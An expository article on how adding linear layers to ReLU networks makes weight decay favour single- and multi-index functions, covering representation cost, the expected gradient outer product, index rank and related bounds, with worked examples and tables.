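# Simplicity bias in ReLU networks with linear layers: the preference for single- and multi-index models

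## Networks, linear layers and functions of few directions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to pick simple functions among the many that fit their training data. Researchers have defined "simple" in several ways. Here, a function of many inputs is simple if its value changes along only one or a few directions in the input space. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2025) proved that adding linear layers to a ReLU network makes functions of this kind fit the data with the smallest value of a very common training penalty, although the added layers do not expand the set of functions the network can compute.

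An overparameterised network has far more adjustable numbers than training examples, and it can usually fit every example exactly in many different ways. Take the three data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through them, and so does a function that follows the line up to x = 1, climbs to 4 at x = 1.5 and drops back to 2 at x = 2. Both are interpolants, functions that pass through every training point and so have zero training error, but at x = 1.5 one predicts 1.5 and the other 4. *Linear Layers in ReLU Networks Promote Learning Single-/Multiple-Index Models* (Parkinson, 2024) starts from a similar pair, two functions that the same kind of network can represent but that generalise differently. Since training error cannot separate them, the architecture, the penalty or the training procedure must determine which one the network learns.

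### Linear layers and what a network can represent

The networks in question are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, which we can write as [t]₊ = max(0, t). With d inputs, one unit computes [wᵀx + b]₊. Its output is zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other side, in the direction w. A shallow ReLU network takes a weighted sum of K such units:

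f(x) = aᵀ[Wx + b]₊ + c

The K rows of the matrix W are the directions of the units, b holds their offsets, a holds the output weights and c is a constant. The graph of f is a continuous surface of flat pieces with creases along K hyperplanes.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies no nonlinearity. Putting such layers in front of the ReLU units gives the architecture that Parkinson and colleagues study:

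f(x) = aᵀ[W_{L−1} ··· W₂W₁x + b]₊ + c

The depth L is the number of weight layers, including the output layer. L = 2 is the ordinary shallow network, and L = 4 has two linear layers on its input side. (Parkinson and colleagues also count the matrix that feeds the ReLU units as linear, so they count L − 1 linear layers.) A similar construction appears in transformers, the architecture of most large language models. Their attention mechanism compares keys with queries using a product of two matrices, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that one can read this factorisation as a linear layer.

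The extra linear layers add no capacity because a product of matrices is itself a matrix. The product of W₁ to W_{L−1} is some matrix W with K rows and d columns, and the shallow network with that W computes the same function. Conversely, for a shallow network with matrix W, setting W₁ to the identity matrix and W₂ to W gives a depth-3 network that computes the same function. With 20 inputs and 100 ReLU units, the inner matrix of the shallow network has 2,000 entries. Adding a linear layer of width 20 raises the count to 2,400 without changing the set of representable functions. This equivalence holds only if the linear layers are wide enough. A linear layer of width 3 would limit the product to rank at most 3 and exclude some functions, which is why Parkinson and colleagues let all widths grow without limit.

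In *Finding Low-Rank Functions Using Linear Layers in Neural Networks*, Parkinson therefore describes the extra layers as a mere reparameterisation that matters because of weight decay. With weight decay, training minimises the average error on the data plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is a small positive number and the biases b and c are not penalised in this version. The same function can need different weights at different depths, so its penalty can also differ. For example, an inner weight of 4 adds 16 to the sum of squares, but writing it as 2 × 2 across two layers adds only 8. A function's representation cost therefore varies with the depth L. It is the smallest sum of squared non-bias weights with which a network of depth L can represent the function, divided by L.

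This makes linear layers a useful experimental control. Adding ordinary ReLU layers to a network changes both the set of representable functions and the penalty on them, so a difference in behaviour could come from either. Linear layers leave that set fixed, so any difference between L = 2 and L = 4 comes from the effect of depth on the penalty or on the path that training takes through the weights.

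### Functions that vary along few directions

A single-index model is a function of the form f(x) = g(vᵀx). It projects the input x onto a direction v, which gives a single number, and applies a function g, called the link function, to that number. A multi-index model uses r projections instead of one and has the form f(x) = g(Vᵀx), where V is a d × r matrix. Liu and Liao (2020), in *Learning functions varying along a central subspace*, list cases where such models fit real problems. For example, gene-expression measurements have thousands of dimensions, but an effective classification of tumour types depends on a subspace of only one or two.

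A function that varies along few directions can still depend on many variables. For example, sin(x₁ + x₂ + ··· + x₂₀) depends on all twenty inputs but varies along only one direction. The definition has to take the smallest r that works, as *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) points out, because sin(x₁ + x₂) is also trivially a function of the two projections x₁ and x₂. With r at its minimum, the r directions span the central subspace. A learning method can at best recover this subspace, not the individual directions, because rotating them within the subspace and rotating the argument of g to match leaves f unchanged.

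To find that subspace from f itself, one can use its gradients. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = V∇g(Vᵀx), so at every point the gradient lies in the central subspace, a fact that Wu and Maggioni (2026), in *The Manifold-Index Model*, take as the starting point for generalising these models. Simply averaging the gradients will not do. For f(x) = x₁², with inputs symmetric about zero, the slopes on the two sides cancel and the average is zero. The expected gradient outer product, or EGOP, avoids the cancellation by averaging the matrices that the gradients form with themselves:

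C_f = E[∇f(X)∇f(X)ᵀ]

The expectation is over an input density that Parkinson and colleagues assume is positive everywhere in the domain. For any unit vector v, vᵀC_f v is the average squared slope of f along v. Eigenvectors of C_f with large eigenvalues are directions in which f varies a lot, and f is constant along eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. For a trained network, C_f can be estimated by the AGOP, the average of the gradient outer products over a finite sample.

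Let f(x₁, x₂) = [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and symmetric about zero. The first component of the gradient is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second is −1 when x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each input is positive half the time, so both diagonal entries of the EGOP C_f equal 1/2. Both inputs are positive a quarter of the time, so the off-diagonal entries equal −1/4. The eigenvalues are 3/4, along (1, −1), and 1/4, along (1, 1). So f varies in every direction of the plane, but its average squared slope along (1, −1) is three times that along (1, 1). By contrast, [x₁ + x₂]₊ is a single-index model. Its gradient is (1, 1) half the time and zero otherwise, so all four entries of its EGOP equal 1/2 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.

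Parkinson and colleagues use this matrix to define three terms. The singular values of a function are the square roots of the eigenvalues of its EGOP. They are about 0.87 and 0.5 for the first example, and 1 and 0 for the second. The index rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The principal subspace is the range of the EGOP, which is the span of the directions along which the function varies. For a multi-index model, the principal subspace lies inside the central subspace, and the two are equal when the EGOP of the link function has full rank.

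Index rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, and a trained network almost never has a singular value of exactly zero. If the second term of the example is shrunk to a thousandth, giving [x₁]₊ − 0.001[x₂]₊, the index rank is still 2, although a plot of the function looks just like that of a single-index model. Its smaller singular value is about 0.0006. The effective index rank counts only the singular values above a chosen threshold ε. With ε = 0.001, the level that Parkinson and colleagues use in their experiments, this function has effective index rank 1. This measure is somewhat arbitrary, because doubling f doubles every singular value, and a different input density changes them too. An effective index rank therefore means little without its threshold and the scale of the function. The exact index rank doesn't depend on the scale, and it doesn't depend on the density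 as long as the density is positive throughout the domain.

Principal component analysis (PCA) also returns a few directions, but it finds those in which the *inputs* vary most and does not use the function being learned. Suppose x₁ ranges uniformly over [−10, 10], x₂ over [−1, 1], and the function to learn is [x₂]₊. The first principal component is the x₁ axis, with 99 per cent of the variance, while the EGOP's only non-zero entry is 1/2, in the diagonal position for x₂. Compressing these inputs to one dimension with PCA therefore discards the only coordinate the function depends on. Parkinson and colleagues ran a similar comparison in two dimensions on data from a function of index rank 1. The network of depth 4 came close to the true one-directional structure, but the shallow network did not. PCA followed by a shallow network also failed, because PCA had projected the data onto the wrong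 line.

Index rank misses some kinds of low-dimensional structure. Suppose f is defined on a ring in the plane and depends only on the angle. At any given point f varies only along the tangent, but the tangent turns around the ring, so the EGOP, which averages over the whole ring, has rank 2. For this reason, Kokot, Hemmady and colleagues (2026), who study functions like this in *Local EGOP for Continuous Index Learning*, compute a separate EGOP around each point. Wu and Maggioni's model replaces the fixed subspace with a curved surface, and multi-index models are its flat case. A bias towards low index rank favours this flat case and does not necessarily help with functions that are low-dimensional in other ways.

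### What few directions are worth in data

Index rank matters because it affects how fast the error can fall as the number of samples n grows. The minimax rate describes how the lowest error that any method can guarantee over a class of functions shrinks with n. For functions of d inputs with smoothness s (roughly, s = 2 means that the slope changes at a bounded rate), the minimax mean squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). If the functions vary only within an r-dimensional subspace, it is of order n^(−2s/(2s+r)).

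Wu and Maggioni derive both rates from a trade-off between the error of a local fit and the error from noise. To predict f at a point, one fits a simple curve to the samples within a distance b. A function of smoothness s differs from this fit by about b^s, which gives a squared error of about b^(2s). Noise adds an error of about 1/(nb^d), because the neighbourhood holds about nb^d samples in d dimensions. Setting the two errors equal gives b = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the first rate follows. If f depends only on r known directions, the neighbourhood can extend without limit in all the others, so it holds about nb^r samples and r replaces d throughout.

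With s = 2, d = 20 and n = 1,000, the first formula gives a neighbourhood of width 0.75. For inputs between 0 and 1, this spans three quarters of the range in each coordinate, yet the neighbourhood contains only about three samples. With one known direction, the width is 0.25 and the neighbourhood contains 250 samples. The table shows the resulting errors, with all constants set to one.

| Directions of variation | Error at n = 1,000 | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
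|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 320 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 32,000 |
| 20 (no structure) | 0.32 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

In practice the directions are unknown. Charles Stone conjectured in 1982 that the better rate still holds, and Gaïffas and Lecué (2007), in *Optimal rates and adaptation in the single-index model using aggregation*, proved it for r = 1. Their method fits a one-dimensional curve along each direction in a fine grid, then averages the curves with weights that depend on how well each predicts held-out data. For larger r, Liu and Liao proved that a method which first estimates the central subspace reaches the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, under conditions on the inputs and on f. When error is measured at a single fixed point, however, Serdyukova (2026), in *Pointwise minimax lower bounds under a multi-index constraint*, showed that no method can avoid a logarithmic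 penalty for not knowing the directions. For one direction and n = 1,000, that penalty multiplies the squared error by about 4.7.

The figure of 0.004 for the single-index model is also too low because it omits a term that depends on the input dimension. *Estimating composite functions by model selection* (2011) gives an error bound for multi-index models in which the input dimension appears only in a separate remainder term, and briefly argues that this term is unavoidable. A linear function of d inputs is already a single-index model, and estimating its d coefficients from noisy data leaves an error of order d/n. Here that error is 20/1,000, or 0.02, five times the supposed total. With constants again set to one, the remainder is the larger of the two terms until n passes 3.2 million. A fairer comparison at n = 1,000 is thus 0.024 against 0.32, still more than a tenfold improvement. Bruna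 and Hsu find the same scaling in the number of samples needed to locate an r-dimensional subspace to within ε, which is on the order of dr/ε². The procedure that achieves this searches a fine net of candidate subspaces and is generally intractable, and for many link functions the best known efficient algorithms need more data.

None of this yet shows that linear layers help. Francis Bach proved in 2017, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge, that shallow networks of minimal cost can already attain the minimax rate for multi-index models, so extra linear layers cannot improve the exponent. They could improve the constants in front of the rate, which can easily decide whether a network is useful at a thousand samples. Parkinson and colleagues support this narrower claim with experiments but offer no generalisation bound.

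### The cheapest function and the function that training reaches

In this literature, "bias" refers to two kinds of claim. The first is about which function has the smallest penalty among all the functions that fit the data. The second is about which function gradient descent reaches when it starts from random weights and stops after a finite time.

Gradient descent can miss the minimum-norm solution even in a model with two weights. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example be x = (1, 0) with label 1. Any weights with w₁ = 1 fit the example, and the solution with the smallest norm has w₂ = 0. The error does not depend on w₂, so gradient descent without weight decay never changes it. Training that starts at (0, 5) therefore ends at (1, 5), and the learned function varies mostly along x₂, about which the data contain no information. Weight decay corrects this slowly, because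 it shrinks w₂ by a small fixed proportion at each step, and a run that stops early keeps part of the 5. In a ReLU network, the training objective is also not convex, so gradient descent may settle at a point other than the minimum-norm solution.

A theorem about minimisers settles the first claim but leaves the second open. Parkinson and colleagues note that their theorem describes global and near-global minimisers, and that they do not analyse the dynamics of any training algorithm. The second claim needs either a proof that follows the training steps or measurements of trained networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) treats training and the solution with the smallest weights separately, even for a single ReLU unit. Once the set of examples that activate the unit stops changing, gradient descent makes the same updates as it would for a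 linear model trained on those examples alone. A separate lemma, with its own proof, covers the solution with the smallest weights.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) reports an experiment with a shallow network of 1,000 ReLU units, trained with very small random initial weights and weight decay on nine examples with two inputs each. After two million steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which updates the weights on randomly drawn examples), the units had collapsed into clusters, and units in the same cluster differed by at most 0.045 degrees. This is direct evidence of where training leads, but only for one small problem and a network without linear layers.

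A trained network may have low effective index rank because of weight decay, but small initial weights or gradient descent itself could also be the cause. Identifying the cause requires runs that vary these factors separately. A trained network with high index rank does not refute the theorem about cost, because training may have stopped before reaching the minimum.

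## How linear layers turn weight decay into a penalty on rank

Parkinson and colleagues write the representation cost R_L(f) as the smallest value of

C_L(θ) = (1/L) (‖a‖² + ‖W₁‖_F² + ··· + ‖W_{L−1}‖_F²)

among all networks of depth L, with weights θ, that compute f. Here ‖W‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of W. (Strictly, the cost is an infimum, which networks may approach without reaching.)

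Training with weight decay minimises the average error on the data plus λC_L(θ). The error depends on θ only through the function f, so the minimisation splits into two stages. First we find the cheapest weights for each function, which replaces C_L(θ) by R_L(f). Then we choose the function that minimises

average error of f + λR_L(f)

This is regression with R_L as the penalty. When λ is very small, the error term dominates until the fit is nearly exact, and R_L then selects among the interpolants. The factor 1/L simplifies later formulas, but it matters when comparing depths. Multiplying the plain sum of squares by μ corresponds to λ = Lμ, so adding layers at a fixed μ also increases the weight on R_L.

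Since the biases are not penalised, shifting all the inputs by a constant vector leaves R_L unchanged. Parkinson and colleagues caution that penalising the biases too may change which functions have the smallest penalty. For example, in shallow networks with one input, the interpolant with the smallest penalty is unique if the biases are penalised, but not necessarily if they aren't.

### The cost at depth 2

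Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out the shallow case, building on a 2014 argument by Behnam Neyshabur and co-authors. A single unit contributes a[wᵀx + b]₊ to the output. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this contribution unchanged, because [ct]₊ = c[t]₊. The unit's share of the cost becomes ½(a²/c² + c²‖w‖²), which is smallest when the two terms are equal, and its value is then |a|‖w‖. With a = 8 and ‖w‖ = 2, for instance, the share is 34. Taking c = 2 turns both numbers into 4 and lowers the share to 16, which is 8 × 2. If we now rescale every unit so that its inner vector has length 1, the total is

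R₂(f) = the smallest possible |a₁| + |a₂| + ··· + |a_K|, given ‖w_k‖ = 1 for every k

The penalty on squares has become an ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values that lasso regression uses to set coefficients to zero. It favours networks with few active units. For N data points, there is always a fit with the smallest possible penalty that uses at most N + 1 units, however wide the network, but training may reach a different one. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum penalty of 4.35 with different functions. This can happen because bending the graph gradually over an interval adds the same penalty as bending it sharply at one point, provided the total change of slope is the same.

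With one input, the cost has an explicit formula:

R₂(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)|dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral adds up all changes of slope, including the jumps at creases. The straight line y = x through the earlier points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) has no creases, but its slope is 1 at both ends, so its penalty is 2. The function [x]₊ passes through the same points and has a penalty of only 1. The interpolant that climbs to 4 at x = 1.5 has slopes of 1, 6 and −4, so its penalty is at least 5 + 10 = 15 from the two jumps in slope.

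*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) extended this formula to d inputs by replacing the second derivative with an expression built on the Radon transform, which gives a function's integral over every hyperplane. Roughly, R₂ is found by differentiating these integrals d + 1 times with respect to the hyperplane's position and adding up the absolute values. A function with low R₂ is still smooth in this sense. For example, the paper showed that the R₂ of a round bump of fixed height grows like 1/ε as its radius ε shrinks.

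For given output weights, however, the ℓ1 norm does not depend on the directions of the units. The functions [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ and [x₁]₊ − [x₁ − 1]₊ both have R₂ = 2, although the first varies in two directions and the second in only one. With added linear layers, the penalties on these two functions differ.

### The cheapest way to factor a matrix

In a deeper network, the cost depends on how cheaply a product of P = L − 1 matrices can equal W.

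If P positive numbers have product s, the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal s^(1/P), and this minimum is P·s^(2/P). For s = 16, the minimum is 256 with one factor of 16, 32 with two factors of 4, and 16 with four factors of 2.

For a matrix, the same argument applies to each singular value. The singular value decomposition of W is W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. W is the product of P factors if the first is Σ^(1/P)Vᵀ, the last is UΣ^(1/P) and the others are Σ^(1/P). Multiplying by U or Vᵀ in this way does not change the Frobenius norm, so every factor has the same squared norm, σ₁^(2/P) + σ₂^(2/P) + ···.

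No other factorisation is cheaper. The Schatten-q quasi-norm ‖W‖_q is the ℓq quasi-norm of the singular values, so ‖W‖_q^q = σ₁^q + σ₂^q + ···. A version of Hölder's inequality states that ‖AB‖_p ≤ ‖A‖_s‖B‖_t whenever 1/p = 1/s + 1/t. Applying it repeatedly, with the Frobenius norm (exponent 2) for every factor, bounds ‖W‖_{2/P} by the product of the factors' Frobenius norms. The inequality between geometric and arithmetic means then bounds ‖W‖_{2/P}^(2/P) by the average of their squares:

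‖W‖_{2/P}^(2/P) ≤ (1/P) (‖W₁‖_F² + ··· + ‖W_P‖_F²)

The factorisation above attains equality. Substituting P = L − 1 into the definition of R_L gives a lemma of Parkinson and colleagues:

R_L(f) = inf { (1/L)‖a‖² + ((L−1)/L)‖W‖_q^q }, with q = 2/(L − 1)

The infimum is over *shallow* networks that compute f, and the added linear layers affect only the penalty on W. At L = 2 the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm, and at L = 3 it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. As L grows, q falls towards zero and each positive singular value's contribution approaches 1, so the penalty approaches the rank of W.

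The table gives the inner-layer term ‖W‖_q^q for a matrix with singular values (2, 0) and one with (1, 1). The last column shows how much a singular value of 0.01 contributes.

| Depth L | Exponent q | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | A value of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 1.19 | 2 | 0.32 |

At L = 2 the matrix of rank 2 has the smaller penalty, because squaring makes the one large singular value of the other matrix count for more. The penalties are equal at L = 3, and for larger L the matrix of rank 1 has the smaller one. The last column shows why small singular values tend to vanish. A singular value of 0.01 barely affects the function at any depth, but at L = 9 its penalty is more than a quarter of the penalty on a singular value of 2.

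### Allowing for the scale of each unit

The inner-layer term alone does not determine a function's cost, because changes in the output weights can offset changes in the inner ones. Take f(x) = [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, with W the identity matrix and a = (1, −1). At L = 3, the expression inside the infimum is (1/3) × 2 + (2/3) × 2 = 2. Doubling W and halving a leaves f unchanged but raises the expression to 2.83. To compare functions, we therefore need a form of the cost that does not change under such rescalings.

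Ongie and Willett (2022), in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, derived one by optimising over the rescalings in advance. They give each unit k its own positive factor, which multiplies its output weight and divides its inner vector. Optimising first over a scale common to all units makes the two terms of the penalty equal and turns their weighted sum into a product, just as it did for a single unit at L = 2. A change of variables then moves the output weights inside the matrix. The result depends on the weights only through the matrix M whose k-th row is a_k w_k:

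Φ_L(M) = inf ‖D_λ⁻¹M‖_q^(2/L), over all λ with ‖λ‖ = 1 and every λ_k > 0

Here D_λ is the diagonal matrix with the entries of λ, so D_λ⁻¹M is M with its k-th row divided by λ_k. The representation cost R_L(f) is the smallest Φ_L(M) among the shallow networks that compute f. At L = 2, Φ_L(M) equals the sum of the lengths of the rows of M, which matches the ℓ1 formula. For L > 2, neither paper gives a closed formula that covers every M.

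Ongie and Willett did find one for an important special case. Suppose every inner vector has length 1 and lies along one of m mutually perpendicular directions, and let A_j be the sum of the absolute output weights of the units along direction j. Then

Φ_L = A₁^(2/L) + A₂^(2/L) + ··· + A_m^(2/L)

Units along the same direction add up as in the ℓ1 norm, but each separate direction contributes its own term, and a small power makes each term close to 1. The two functions that had equal penalties at L = 2 therefore have different penalties in deeper networks. In [x₁]₊ − [x₁ − 1]₊, both units share a direction, so A₁ = 2 and the penalty is 2^(2/L), which is 1.59 at L = 3 and 1.32 at L = 5. In [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, the directions differ, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 at every depth. No other way of writing this second function lowers its penalty, because any network that computes it needs units along both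 creases.

The formula also shows that the representation cost is not convex when L > 2. Doubling f doubles R₂(f) but multiplies R_L(f) by only 2^(2/L), whereas a convex penalty that is zero at the zero function must at least double. The cost is convex at L = 2, as Savarese and colleagues point out, even though the training problem in the weights is not.

### Alignment against sparsity

Ongie and Willett found that adding linear layers does not always change which interpolants minimize R_L. For functions of one input, R_L(f) = R₂(f)^(2/L), which increases with R₂(f), so the same interpolants are minimizers at every depth. The same holds for functions of many inputs if all the training points lie on one line. More generally, if the training inputs span only a subspace, every minimizer is constant in directions perpendicular to it, even at L = 2, because any part of W₁ perpendicular to the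 subspace increases the weight decay penalty without affecting the fit.

Depth matters when the inputs spread over many directions but a function of fewer directions could still fit the labels. Using fewer directions can lower the weight decay penalty, but it may also require larger output weights or more units, which raise the penalty. Ongie and Willett study this trade-off with training inputs on two rays from the origin, more than 90 degrees apart. One interpolant, f, has units that point along the two rays. Another, g, has all its units on a single line, parallel to the difference between the unit vectors of the rays. Projecting the data onto this line shortens distances by the factor sin(φ/2), where φ is the angle between the rays, so g needs output weights that are larger by 1/sin(φ/2). At L = 2, this always gives g a larger penalty than f.

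Suppose f has one unit per ray, with output weights 3 and 1. The costs are then as follows.

| Angle between the rays | Depth L | f, two directions | g, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99° | 2 | 4 | 5.26 |
| 99° | 3 | 3.07 | 3.02 |
| 93.6° | 2 | 4 | 5.49 |
| 93.6° | 3 | 3.08 | 3.11 |
| 93.6° | 4 | 2.73 | 2.34 |

With one linear layer (L = 3), the aligned function g has the smaller weight decay penalty at 99 degrees but the larger one at 93.6. Ongie and Willett report the same reversal between these two angles for their own data. The unequal output weights, 3 and 1, partly explain it. If both weights were 1, a condition that Ongie and Willett prove would imply that g has the smaller penalty at every angle between 90 and 180 degrees. With a second linear layer, g has the smaller penalty at both angles even with weights 3 and 1.

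Some directions are much worse than this one. Projecting scattered points onto an arbitrary line usually puts points with very different labels next to each other, and a function along that line must zigzag to fit them. Its units are all aligned, so W has rank 1, but the sum of its output weights can be very large. The best direction therefore depends on the labels as well as the inputs. But if two interpolants have the same R₂ and only one of them has all its units aligned, that one has the smaller R₃.

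### Bounds for every function

These results concern the matrix of inner weights, and most of the explicit comparisons stop at L = 3. Suzanna Parkinson then joined Ongie and Willett in restating the cost in terms of the function itself, in the paper that Parkinson and colleagues published in the SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science in 2025. Their central quantity is the mixed variation of order q, the Schatten-q quasi-norm of the square root of the EGOP. Writing σ_k(f) for the singular values of f,

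MV(f, q) = (σ₁(f)^q + σ₂(f)^q + ··· + σ_d(f)^q)^(1/q)

Because of the square root, doubling f doubles its mixed variation. As q falls to zero, MV(f, q)^q tends to the index rank, but at moderate q it stays small for functions that vary mostly along one direction. For example, [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ and [x₁]₊ − 0.001[x₂]₊ both have index rank 2, but when the inputs are independent and symmetric about zero and q = 0.4, MV(f, q)^q is 1.70 for the first and 0.92 for the second.

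The main theorem of Parkinson and colleagues bounds the representation cost on both sides, for every function f that a shallow ReLU network can compute and every L ≥ 2:

max( MV(f, 2/L)^(2/L), R₂(f)^(2/L) ) ≤ R_L(f) ≤ rank_I(f)^((L−2)/L) · R₂(f)^(2/L)

where rank_I(f) is the index rank. According to the upper bound, a function is cheap if it has low index rank and is smooth in the sense of having a small R₂. A method that explicitly fits a single-index model with a smooth link function therefore keeps R_L small too, whether or not it uses a neural network. The lower bound works in the other direction: a function with small R_L must have a small R₂ and a small mixed variation. For index rank 1, the upper bound equals the second term of the lower one, so R_L(f) = R₂(f)^(2/L) exactly.

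For [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, whose singular values are 0.87 and 0.5, the bounds take these values:

| Depth L | R₂ term | Mixed-variation term | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.54 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

The true cost is 2 at every depth in the table. The smoothness term gives the better lower bound at small depths, and the mixed variation does from L = 4 on. The R₂ column also gives the exact cost of the single-index function [x₁]₊ − [x₁ − 1]₊, so the theorem alone proves that this function has a lower cost at L = 5 and L = 9. At L = 3 the bounds leave a tie, which the exact formula resolves.

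**Proof of the upper bound and the smoothness term.** Both follow from comparing the Schatten and Frobenius norms. If a matrix has r non-zero singular values, its Schatten-q quasi-norm for q ≤ 1 is at least its Frobenius norm and at most r^(1/q − 1/2) times that norm. With q = 2/(L − 1), the exponent of r is (L − 2)/2. Applying this to D_λ⁻¹M, raising everything to the power 2/L and minimising over λ gives

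Φ₂(M)^(2/L) ≤ Φ_L(M) ≤ rank(M)^((L−2)/L) · Φ₂(M)^(2/L)

Minimising the left-hand inequality over all networks that compute f yields the R₂ term. The right-hand inequality still contains the rank of a weight matrix, which can exceed the index rank. For example, adding the units [x₂]₊ and −[x₂]₊ to a network leaves f unchanged but may give M an extra direction. Parkinson and colleagues remove such directions by projecting every inner vector onto the principal subspace of f. Since f is constant perpendicular to that subspace, the projected network still computes f, and projecting never increases a singular value. On a bounded domain, the proof needs an extra step for units whose creases lie outside the domain. We can therefore take the rank of M to be the index rank.

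**Proof of the mixed-variation term.** The gradient of f at x is the sum of the rows a_k w_k over the units active at x. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives

C_f = MᵀHM

where the entry H_jk is the probability that units j and k are both active. In the example M has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and H has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 off it, which reproduces the EGOP computed earlier. It follows that H^(1/2)M has the same singular values as f. Now insert D_λD_λ⁻¹ between H^(1/2) and M and apply Hölder's inequality once more:

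MV(f, 2/L) ≤ ‖H^(1/2)D_λ‖_F · ‖D_λ⁻¹M‖_{2/(L−1)}

The first factor is at most 1, because its square is the sum of λ_k²H_kk, where each H_kk is a probability and the λ_k² add up to 1. Minimising the second factor over λ and over networks gives R_L(f)^(L/2), and taking the power 2/L completes the proof.

This last step loosens the bound because replacing each H_kk by 1 ignores how often a unit is active. A unit that responds to one input in a hundred adds little to the EGOP, but weight decay penalizes its weights as much as any other unit's. R_L does not depend on the input density, but the singular values do, so the lower bound holds for every positive density on the domain and can be much tighter for some than for others.

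Parkinson had presented the theorem in October 2024 with mixed variation of order 2/(L − 1). The order 2/L in the paper gives a slightly stronger bound, because lowering the order never decreases the mixed variation. The paper also extends the results to networks with several outputs, with Jacobian matrices in place of gradients. The index rank then counts the directions along which at least one output varies. Two outputs that each vary along a different single direction have a joint index rank of 2.

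### The cost at large depth

Let r be the index rank of f and σ_r(f) its smallest non-zero singular value. The mixed-variation term is a sum of r powers, each at least σ_r(f)^(2/L), so the theorem implies

r · σ_r(f)^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f) ≤ r^((L−2)/L) · R₂(f)^(2/L)

As L grows with f fixed, the powers of σ_r(f) and R₂(f) tend to 1, so both sides tend to r. In the limit of infinite depth, the representation cost of a function equals its index rank, and smoothness no longer affects the cost.

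Any function of lower index rank must then eventually become cheaper than one of higher index rank, even if its R₂ is much larger. Parkinson and colleagues give an explicit depth for this. Let f have index rank r and g a higher index rank s. Then R_L(f) < R_L(g) for every L above

L₀ = 1 + 2 · (log R₂(f) − log r − log σ_s(g)) / (log s − log r)

The threshold rises with the logarithm of R₂(f), so even a very rough function of few directions becomes competitive after a moderate number of layers. It also rises as the weakest direction of g becomes weaker. For f = [x₁]₊ − [x₁ − 1]₊ and g = [x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊, the formula gives L₀ = 5, although f already has the smaller penalty from L = 3 on. If g is [x₁]₊ − 0.001[x₂]₊ instead, L₀ is about 24. The exact penalties are then 2^(2/L) for f and 1 + 0.001^(2/L) for g, and the penalty for f becomes smaller at L = 9.

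L₀ is thus sufficient but can be far from sharp, and it applies only to a given pair of functions. Shrinking the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.000001 moves the actual crossing from L = 9 to L = 13, and smaller coefficients move it further. At any finite depth, some functions of index rank 2 with a weak enough second direction still have a smaller penalty than f.

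## What the lowest-cost fits to the data look like

Parkinson and colleagues also bound the effective index rank of the lowest-cost interpolant itself, because comparing the costs of two given functions does not show which interpolant has the lowest cost. For any dataset, their bound decreases as the depth L grows.

### A bound on the effective index rank

Let D be the set of training points. The rank-s interpolation cost I_s(D) is the smallest R₂ of any interpolant with index rank at most s. It measures how rough a function must be to fit the data using only s directions. Allowing more directions cannot raise this cost, so I₁(D) is the largest value. I_d(D), which allows all d input directions, is the cost of the best shallow fit.

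Suppose f̂ has the smallest R_L among all interpolants, and t of its singular values exceed a threshold ε. Then, for every s from 1 to d,

t · ε^(2/L) < MV(f̂, 2/L)^(2/L) ≤ R_L(f̂) ≤ s^((L−2)/L) · I_s(D)^(2/L)

The first inequality holds because the mixed variation on its right is a sum in which t terms exceed ε^(2/L). The second is the lower bound on R_L from the main theorem. For the third, take the interpolant that attains I_s(D). The main theorem's upper bound limits its R_L to the expression on the right, and f̂, as the cheapest interpolant, cannot cost more. Dividing by ε^(2/L) gives a limit on t, which is the effective index rank of f̂:

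rank_{I,ε}(f̂) ≤ min over s of ⌊ s · (I_s(D)/(εs))^(2/L) ⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The ratio I_s(D)/(εs) compares the roughness of the best fit along s directions with the threshold. This ratio is usually large, but raised to the power 2/L it approaches 1 as L grows, which leaves the factor s. The smallest bound may therefore come from an s that allows a smooth fit at moderate depth, but at large depth it comes from s = 1, however rough the fit along one direction is.

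The same inequalities also limit each singular value separately:

σ_t(f̂) ≤ (I_s(D)/s) · (s/t)^(L/2)

With s = 1 and t = 2, the second singular value is at most I₁(D) · 2^(−L/2), so every two additional layers halve this bound.

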